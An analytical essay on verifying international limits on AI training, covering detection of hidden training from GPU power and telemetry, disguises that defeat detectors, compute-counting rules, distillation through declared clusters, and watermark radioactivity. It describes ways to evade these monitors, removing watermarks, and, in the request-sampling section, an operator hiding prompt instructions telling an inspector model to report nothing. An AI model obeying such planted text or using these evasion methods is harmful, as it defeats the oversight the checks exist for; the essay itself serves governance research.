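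Even on a single chip, power dips briefly during the optimiser step because memory speed limits it. The step reads and writes a great many numbers but does little arithmetic with each.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, also point out that training on a token uses about three times as much energy as reading it, because of the backward pass. They consider this the hardest constraint for an evader to escape. But a power meter doesn't count tokens, so energy use alone can't distinguish training from a service that reads three times as much text.

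### Recognising training

Gargiulo and Kulp's *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* describes 930 five-second recordings of the current drawn by one Nvidia H200. They recorded inference and three kinds of training for each of 17 open language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, along with 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Their detector is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It first separates AI from other work, then training from inference.

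The detector correctly classified 97% of recordings of models it had not encountered, while always guessing "training" would have scored 55%. Accuracy was still 95% when Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the sampling rate by a factor of 256, so the detector doesn't depend on very fast equipment.

They also tried four ways of disguising training as inference, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. The detector caught at least 99% of recordings for three disguises it had not seen, but only 48% to 88% for the fourth, depending on the model. Adding a check for the optimiser step's power dip raised this to at least 98%.

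Rahman and Tajdari built a detector that used the chips' own counters, read once a second. They tested 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised, and 40 inference workloads on nine models of Nvidia chip, as well as some non-AI work. The detector classified 98.2% of half-minute windows correctly, identifying 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagging 3.1% of everything else. It caught all the disguises included in its training data, but only 43% to 87% of the hardest ones when they were left out. The designers of those hardest disguises had been able to study an earlier version of the detector. Disguised training was easier to catch when it was spread over several chips, with a detection rate of at least 99.6%.

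A 3.1% false-positive rate is high for continuous monitoring. A chip running only inference would produce 2,880 half-minute windows a day, about 88 of which would raise false alarms. A verifier could ignore isolated alarms, but this would not help if one kind of inference always looked like training. Some measures do show such overlap. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 non-training set-ups and found that 35% did as much arithmetic per byte of memory traffic as training does. They therefore rely on how the readings change over time.

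Both experiments used at most eight chips at once. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the training rhythm in the power supply of a whole facility. Real measurements at that scale are proprietary, so they used simulated ones. With at least two readings per second, five minutes of data was enough to detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms on 1% of inference samples. Against the most effective disguise they found, the detection rate fell as low as 27% with five minutes of data, but was 87% with a full day. In a small test, that disguise also raised the computation needed to reach the same result by 93%.

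Kimpson and colleagues based their simulated training on published measurements, but they had to build their own model of inference power use and have not checked it against a real service. The false-alarm rate is therefore the less certain figure.

### Recognising declared work

A verifier can also check whether a chip is doing its declared work, which requires no examples of training. The verifier records the chip's power use or telemetry during each permitted job, then raises an alarm whenever later readings differ from those recordings. *ShadowScope* (2025) applies a similar idea to the small programs that run on a chip, comparing each with a trusted reference run.

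*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this approach on one H200 and a model with 168 million parameters, using 23.4 hours of recordings. The detector learned only from recordings of the chip generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle. It flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows that contained training, including disguised training. It wrongly flagged 0.6% of windows when the chip was generating text and 0.1% when it was idle.

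Kimpson's continuous monitor raised an alarm once three windows out of five were flagged. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds of the start. The episodes lasted from five seconds to four minutes. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for most of that time and generated text for only 28 minutes. Even with no false alarms in those 28 minutes, the true rate during text generation could be as high as six per hour.

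An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip did something undeclared. Training and undeclared non-AI work received similar scores, so the score can't be used to distinguish them. The alarm also went off when the chip ran the training computations but discarded every update, leaving the model unchanged. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an investigation but doesn't establish a violation. The cause might be an honest mistake or a job somebody forgot to declare.

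The method depends on good reference recordings. When Kimpson left the idle state out of them, the alarm was on for 99.97% of idle time, so a verifier would quickly notice the error. A more dangerous mistake was to leave idle out of the recordings from which the detector learned normal work, but keep it in the separate set used to choose the alarm threshold. The threshold then rose so high that the monitor missed all 188 training episodes, and it raised no false alarms to reveal the problem. Training during the reference recordings can cause the same failure.

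A verifier therefore has to supervise the recordings and regularly test the monitor with known training. The recordings should also cover several days, because a monitor using references from a few minutes of text generation on one day flagged 29% of text generation on other days.

Real services would be harder to cover with recordings. Kimpson's declared work involved one small model, while a large operator may serve dozens of models with constantly changing demand. Kimpson did not test how many recordings such a service would require.

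### A cluster that never runs the optimiser step

Gargiulo and Kulp found that the optimiser step made training particularly recognisable. In all three routes, that step happens at the hidden site, where the verifier has no sensor.

None of the datasets behind these experiments lists rollout generation, bulk generation of training data, or backward passes without an optimiser step.

- Gargiulo and Kulp made sure that every training recording contained at least one complete optimiser step. Their inference recordings cover only the reading of text, not its generation.
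- Rahman and Tajdari included many language models generating answers, but they name the serving of many users at once as a gap in their data.
- Kimpson's dataset has text generation and prompt reading, but only as ordinary declared work.
- *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* covers training and inference with Llama and Qwen models, and training of two older kinds of network.
- NLR's *Dataset of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, from a US energy laboratory, labels each job as either inference or training.

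Kimpson refitted Gargiulo and Kulp's detector to their published recordings, once with the disguised examples and once without, then applied both versions to the H200 data. Neither version flagged any ordinary text generation as training. Rollouts and synthetic data are produced by the same kind of computation as ordinary text generation, so a detector of this type would probably not flag them either.

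The two versions of the detector gave different results for prompt reading. The one fitted to examples of disguised training flagged all of it as training, while the other flagged 2.4%. Kimpson used different equipment, and the refitted detectors were somewhat less accurate than the originals. A declared cluster that scores attempts, filters documents or calculates a reference model's probabilities mostly reads text, so it might set off some training detectors. A company that summarises legal documents might set them off too, and inspectors who followed up on either alarm would find only inference.

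Large batch jobs could cause a similar problem for a facility meter. Kimpson and colleagues warn that offline batch inference may repeat the same operations on many chips in sync, which could make power draw rise and fall as it does in training. Bulk data generation might therefore raise an alarm, but the operator could truthfully explain it as declared batch inference.

Gradient computation is the least certain case, because the cluster runs the backward pass but not the optimiser step. A memory counter might pick up the extra data that the backward pass stores. But in Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, the backward pass looked more like inference than the optimiser step did on at least one measure. Frequencies above 20 kilohertz made up 0.39% of the signal's power during inference, 0.45% during the backward pass and 1.47% during the optimiser step. The backward pass also lacked the optimiser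 step's deep dip, so the rule that made the detector work on the hardest disguise would not help here. Other differences at low frequencies might still reveal a backward pass.

The rhythm could also be weaker, because a cluster with fixed weights can add up gradients for much longer before its chips have to exchange them.

Kimpson's check for declared work seems more promising here, since no inference job includes a backward pass. The runs that discarded their updates come closest to testing this, and the monitor flagged every window. But those runs apparently still calculated each update, which may have contributed to the signal. An inexpensive experiment would be to record the same model without that step and see whether the monitor still flags it.

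| Work on the declared cluster | Optimiser step? | "Is this training?" | "Is this the declared work?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Yes | Alarm | Alarm |
| Gradients for a remote model | No | Untested | Alarm likely |
| Rollouts or synthetic data from the declared model | No | Probably no alarm | Probably no alarm |
| Scoring and filtering with the declared model | No | Depends on the detector | Probably no alarm |

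Answering both questions would not reveal the rollouts and synthetic data, because the cluster is running its declared model and is not training. The verifier could try to define the declared work more narrowly, for example as conversations with customers, and treat bulk generation as a separate workload. Nobody has tested whether a current probe can distinguish the two. The reference recordings for a real service would have to include short and long answers at both quiet and busy times, and a range that wide would probably cover rollouts as well.

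### How much hidden computation total power can rule out

Total energy could also show that a cluster did more computation than its operator declared, whatever kind it was. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how tight such a limit can be. They assume that nobody can falsify the meter, that the declared work really ran, and that the verifier can confirm its number format. They write the energy used over a period as

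E = r_d C_d + r_h C_h + E₀

where C_d and C_h are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, r_d and r_h are the energy per operation for each, and E₀ is overhead such as idle power. The verifier knows E and C_d but not the other quantities. The energy per operation depends on the clock speed and even on the numbers being multiplied. The verifier can only say that r_d lies between a low and a high value, and that E₀ lies within some range ΔE₀. The hidden work that could escape notice is then at most

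C_h = [(r_d,high − r_d,low) C_d + ΔE₀] / r_h,low

The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

Kimpson and colleagues measured these ranges on an Nvidia A100, which can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Declared work took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, overhead varied by 41 watts, and hidden work took as little as 0.51 picojoules per operation.

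Suppose the declared work uses 42% of the chip's capacity, or 131 trillion operations per second. That work alone could draw anywhere from 144 to 287 watts, a difference of 143 watts. Adding the 41 watts of uncertainty about overhead gives 184 watts that the verifier can't account for. At 0.51 picojoules per operation, that is enough for about 360 trillion hidden operations per second, or 1.16 times the chip's capacity in the declared number format. The hidden work can exceed that capacity because it could use 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast.

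This limit is deliberately cautious because it assumes that every condition favors the cheater at once. In a direct test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work worth 0.41 of the chip's capacity without raising total energy above what honest work could have used. The true limit for a verifier with only a meter and a confirmed number format therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16, which is far too loose to enforce a ban on training.

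Replay tightens the limit because the verifier can measure how much energy the declared work takes, instead of allowing for the whole range from 1.10 to 2.19. Some uncertainty remains because the verifier's chips differ slightly from the prover's. Kimpson and colleagues assume a gap of 0.05 picojoules per operation. The worst case then occurs at 83% utilisation, where the declared work accounts for only 13 watts of uncertainty. Together with the 41 watts for overhead, this leaves room for hidden work equal to 0.34 of the chip's capacity. The table shows how further assumptions would reduce that share.

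| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden work that could escape notice, as a share of the chip's capacity |
|---|---|
| Total energy, and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| Also the energy cost of the declared work, from replay at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Also that hidden work costs at least as much per operation as part of a real language model | 0.071 |
| Also that the chip's overhead is never as low as that of a cold, unused chip | 0.059 |

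The improvement from replay depends on knowing the prover's clock speed. Without it, the limit stays at about 1, because the same work can take around 1.5 times as much energy at a different speed and voltage. No method for observing the clock is ready to deploy, though an antenna near the rack might eventually work. The figures also come from one model of chip and rely on its own energy counter rather than an external meter. Kimpson and colleagues have not extended the calculation to a facility with thousands of chips.

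Even the best case, 5.9%, is slightly looser than Clymer's threshold of 5% unexplained compute. It could still help expose a cluster that spent much of its time computing gradients, since the backward passes would add compute beyond the declared total. It would not help detect rollouts or synthetic data generation, which count as declared work.

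## Can rules and checks follow outputs to the place where they are used?

A cluster can run only its declared model, answer ordinary requests and pass every check on weights, traffic, computation and power while its operator copies the answers to a hidden site that trains on them. No measurement of the cluster will distinguish this operator from an honest one. The verifier would need a rule against using the answers this way and a way to find out where they went.

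### Which computation counts as training

Existing laws on frontier AI mostly regulate models by how many arithmetic operations went into them. Crossing a threshold triggers duties such as risk assessment rather than a ban, but the laws' definitions show where a treaty could set its limit.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists "pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning" among the activities to count. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission tells developers to count every forward pass used to generate synthetic data that the public cannot access, including passes for discarded samples. A developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten has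 to count all 100.

Counting the compute used for generation can greatly increase the total. In the earlier example, where one answer in ten passed a checker, generation took 20 operations per parameter for each token kept and training took 6, so the Commission would count 26.

The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, which presumably includes compute used to judge the model's attempts. The guidelines exempt training a reward model but do not mention running one. They also exempt generating publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data may be indistinguishable from other public text. A developer could apparently publish a synthetic dataset and stop counting the compute used to generate it.

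*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, recommends a narrower test, which would count computation that updates the model's weights or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. AlphaGo Zero's games against itself would count. Generating one move took about 54 trillion operations and training on it took 0.1 trillion, so counting only the updates would miss more than 99% of the computation.

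But Erben and colleagues would exclude reusable synthetic text from the count, comparing it to text written by people, though they acknowledge that recital 111 points the other way. Their test would probably also exclude a frozen model's rollouts, because these do not depend on the current state of the model being trained. That seems a poor result for a treaty, since a developer could remove most of a reinforcement-learning run from the count by moving generation to a frozen model.

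California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. According to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. That wording arguably covers rollouts, but it doesn't mention data generation.

The draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters". The definition includes search methods that do not use gradients, so evolution strategies would count, and it names reinforcement learning and self-play. Data generation appears only in a separate definition of methods used to create frontier models.

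| Work by the generating model | EU guidelines | Erben and colleagues' test | SB 53 | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts from the model in training | Counts | Counts | Probably counts | Probably counts |
| Rollouts from a frozen model | Counts unless public | Probably does not count | Unclear | Unclear |
| Judging attempts | Probably counts | Counts unless the scores are reusable | Unclear | Unclear |
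| Writing training text | Counts unless public | Does not count | Not mentioned | Probably does not count |

The draft treaty limits further training of existing models to 10²³ operations. If generating data takes 80% of the operations in a reinforcement-learning run and only the weight updates count toward the limit, a state could use 5 × 10²³ operations in total and still comply. A clause that counted data generation as part of the run that used the data, wherever the generation took place, would close this gap.

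A stricter clause could count all the computation in a model's history, including the training of any model that wrote its data. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so a single R1 answer in the training set would put a new model over the draft's general limit of 10²⁴. So much AI-written text is already on the web that hardly any new language model could comply.

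Even a well-written counting rule would permit some distillation. By the earlier estimate, fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on R1's 800,000 answers took roughly 4 × 10²¹ operations. Generating those answers would add about 5 × 10²⁰, not counting any that were discarded. The draft requires no report or approval below 10²² operations, and it lets people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could perform 10²² operations in 7.3 days. At that rate, this fine-tuning would take about three days.

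The draft allows small training runs because models trained with 10²² operations have so far appeared harmless. That is reasonable for models trained from scratch, but a distilled model starts from a strong base and learns from a stronger teacher. Erben and colleagues cite a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on school maths problems rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning on synthetic data, using about 2% more compute. The findings in *California SB 53* (2025) likewise acknowledge that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

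### Reading a sample of the requests

A treaty might forbid supplying data to a prohibited training run. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests one way to look for violations. After the isolated audit facility replays an answer, software there would check the whole exchange against a list of banned uses. The proposal treats banned use of a permitted model as the hardest violation to detect.

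Even sparse sampling could mean screening millions of requests a day, so language models would have to read them. In a protocol called Agentic Witnessing, a model reads private files and can return only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Anthropic's Clio analyses how customers use Claude and shows staff only high-level summaries. It catches coordinated misuse, but Anthropic does not let it trigger enforcement automatically.

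An inspector model would probably detect a request for 500 programming exercises with unit tests in the same file format. A single competition problem would give it little evidence of training use. If an operator spread 800,000 such problems over 90 days on a service that answers 10 million requests a day, they would make up 0.09% of the traffic, and students might well send more.

Reinforcement learning makes many attempts at each task, and seeing several of them together would be more revealing, but random sampling tends to miss this repetition. An audit that picks one answer in 1,000 has about a 1 in 8,300 chance of picking two or more from a group of 16 attempts. Auditors would do better to choose a task and ask for every answer to it, although an operator could reword the task for each attempt.

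The computing needed would be small, because reading an exchange with a model of similar size takes about as much work as replaying it. False alarms could be a bigger burden. With 10,000 exchanges a day and a false-alarm rate of 1%, inspectors would have to resolve 100 innocent cases every day. A cheating operator might also hide instructions in a prompt that tell the inspector model to report nothing. But auditors can reread old records with better software later, so the operator would have to fool future inspector models too.

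### Customers, caps and destinations

Several researchers have proposed that cloud companies renting out chips for training should have to know who their customers are, as banks do. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) considers extending this duty to inference. Training customers are few, large and easy to identify, whereas inference customers send huge numbers of small requests, many of them generated by software, and monitoring each request intrudes much further on privacy.

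Ansari rated twenty ways to govern inference and found that fifteen already have a commercial technical basis. None was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the service itself. (Ansari also describes the EU's threshold as silent on inference. That is true of inference for customers, but the Commission does count inference that produces non-public training data.)

Identity checks could support a cap on bulk output. R1's distillation set contains about 7 billion tokens, by the earlier estimate. With a cap of 10 million tokens per customer per day, one customer would need almost two years to collect it, but eight customers would need only about three months. Supplying attempts as long as R1's examples at INTELLECT-2's rate of 270,000 a day would take about 240 customers. The Chinese companies in the 2026 distillation dispute allegedly spread their requests over many accounts to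 avoid notice, and a state could invent customers. Inspectors would therefore have to visit a sample of the largest customers to confirm that they exist and have a use for what they buy.

A treaty could also restrict where answers go. If a gateway inside the monitored site encrypted each answer so that only the customer could read it, the operator could not copy conversations on their way out. But the operator could no longer offer features that depend on stored conversations, and a front company for the hidden site could still sign up as a customer.

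Replay requires the operator to keep the text of every request in case the verifier asks for it. A hidden trainer would want that archive, and a month of text from 1,000 chips would fit on a few disks. The archive would therefore have to stay inside the monitored site, on storage that only the audit facility could read.

Withholding the model's output probabilities barely affects honest operators, though a few of their customers need them. This makes distillation harder for outsiders, but a state that owns the model can use its hidden site to recompute the probabilities from the output text.

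### Records of training data

The checks described so far apply to the sender. A verifier could also examine the training that an agreement permits, to see whether a developer has used data it should not have.

Scher and colleagues would require the developer of any training run above 10²² operations to submit all training code and an estimate of the compute, and to give inspectors supervised access to all the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility would both have to approve the run in writing before it began. The inspectors could not take data away, but the treaty's technical body could ask for copies of the model during training.

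The EU asks for much less. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, developers must disclose whether they trained on synthetic data from other AI models and, if so, name those models.

Records from the declared cluster could make such disclosures easier to check. If a developer says that a permitted model generated its training set, the audit facility could look for the same answers in the cluster's archive. An honest developer could then prove where its data came from, but the search could not show that the rest of the dataset was free of synthetic text. Erben and colleagues consider it difficult to tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text, let alone which model generated it.

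They also suggest checking a model's abilities against its declared compute. A model that does much better than others trained with the same amount might have had undeclared help, or it might have had better data or algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, so the comparison would need frequent updating.

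### Traces of the teacher in the student

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a model leaves in its text. In one common design, a secret key and the preceding tokens divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" halves at each step, and the software makes the green tokens slightly more likely. A reader would not notice, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens. If a text has T tokens and G of them are green, the test statistic is

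z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

Ordinary text gives a z near 0. A value above 5 would arise by chance about once in 3.5 million tests.

A student that trains on watermarked text can pick up a weak version of the same preference, which researchers call radioactivity. If the student chose green tokens 52% of the time, about 15,600 tokens of its output would reach z = 5. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues used access to the student's weights to detect the effect when only 5% of the fine-tuning text was watermarked. Without radioactivity, a result that strong would occur less than once in 100,000 tests.

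In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025), Pan, Liu and colleagues later showed two ways to avoid detection by removing the inherited watermark. One is to paraphrase the training text in a targeted way. The other is to correct the student's token choices after training, which preserves what the student has learned.

Under a treaty, the operator of the declared cluster is the suspected cheater, so the verifier could not rely on it to add a watermark. The verifier could use replay to enforce one, because an answer written without the agreed watermark would not match its re-run. But the hidden site could recompute the probabilities without the watermarking software and train the student on those, which would remove much, perhaps all, of the signal.

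The verifier also needs a student model to test, and a state could keep its new model secret. Radioactivity is therefore more useful for investigating a model that someone has released or that inspectors have found.

### Looking for the hidden site

Stolen or copied answers are useful for training only to someone who has chips to train on. Scher and colleagues propose that states move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities within 120 days. They would look for undeclared clusters through sales records, power use, intelligence and short-notice inspections. They expect data centres with 100,000 H100-equivalents to be hard to hide, and think intelligence services could probably find sites down to about 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think sites with fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find.

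The hypothetical 5,000-chip hidden site from earlier falls between the sizes they are confident about and the sizes they are not. Help from a declared cluster makes the smaller, harder-to-find sites more useful.

### People who would know

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to learn about violations from people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. All three could start with little preparation, whereas most of the technical checks need years of development or testing. How well whistleblower programmes work depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. Interviews are less effective if those people can lie well. Intelligence agencies can act without the other side's consent, but outsiders find it hard to confirm their evidence.

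The draft treaty would protect employees, contractors, suppliers and officials who report violations, along with their families and close associates. It would also let American and Chinese officials interview researchers and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Tracking many of them may therefore be feasible.

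A simple formula shows why numbers matter. If each of n people who know about a violation has an independent chance q of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If each person who knows a secret independently has a 1% chance of revealing it within a year, a secret shared by 500 people has a 99% chance of coming out in that time, and one shared by 50 people has a 39% chance. These figures are probably too high, because real participants are not independent. A state would choose loyal ones and threaten the rest.

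Using a declared cluster keeps down the number of people who must know about the secret training. The cluster's staff can run the service honestly without knowing that anyone copies the answers, so only the people who move the data and those at the hidden site need to know. Interviews with the staff could still help if inspectors asked who has access to the archive, who requested the large batch jobs, and whether anyone had ordered an unusual export. A dozen people with 16 chips could fine-tune a small model in secret, but a frontier training run would need many more people, including the hidden site's builders and technicians.

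### Lawful data and false purposes

A ban on generating training data would also stop much harmless work. A hospital might use a large model to write examples for a small one that sorts medical notes, and a factory might do the same for a model that detects faults in its machines. The draft treaty permits small training runs without approval and allows exceptions for areas such as medicine and self-driving cars, so bulk generation would have to remain legal for some customers.

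Customers could lie about why they want a cluster's outputs. An order for 800,000 worked maths problems might come from a company building a tutor for schools, but the same dataset would train a hidden reasoning model equally well. Inspectors could ask to see the tutor, but seeing it would not prove that nobody had copied the data.

Much of a model's output becomes public because people post its answers on forums, publish its code and use it to write web pages. A hidden training site can collect this material as easily as anyone else, and no restriction on the cluster's traffic or customers would prevent it. Public text is less convenient than a dataset generated for training, because the trainer has to find the useful parts and often lacks the reasoning behind an answer.

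Privacy limits how far verifiers can follow outputs. Sealed audits would keep customers' text from a rival government, but customers would still have to accept that a machine may read their conversations to check compliance with a treaty. Visits to large commercial customers intrude less on individuals, and those customers buy the volumes of output that matter most.

### The case for counting chips first

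One could argue that verifiers should spend their effort on finding hidden chips rather than on tracking outputs. Suppose a state hides 1% of its compute, and help from declared clusters makes that 1% train five times as fast. Stopping the help would cut the pace to a fifth, and so would finding four-fifths of the hidden chips. Finding the chips would also slow pretraining and everything else the hidden site does. It would give the verifier much clearer evidence as well, because a hidden data centre is itself a violation, while a copied dataset has many innocent explanations.

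This argument is persuasive for large training runs, and the draft treaty broadly follows it. Scher and colleagues focus on locating chips and preventing training, and note that controls on inference would have to be more invasive.

Searching for hidden training sites becomes less effective as the sites get smaller. If the compute needed for a given ability kept falling by two-thirds each year, a job that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,100 in two years and 120 in four, which is close to the size that Scher and colleagues think may be very hard to find. They propose restricting research on algorithms partly to prevent this. If those restrictions didn't fully work, limits on bulk output would matter more, because they would slow the sites that the search had missed.

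Neither approach would stop someone from distilling an existing model into a smaller one on 16 chips. But a student model that only copies its teacher's answers is unlikely to get far beyond the teacher, which limits the damage. The choice of which models may keep running therefore also determines how much a hidden site can gain from distilling them. Scher and colleagues want a halt before any model becomes dangerous through use alone, and the same reasoning applies to models whose answers would be dangerous to train on.
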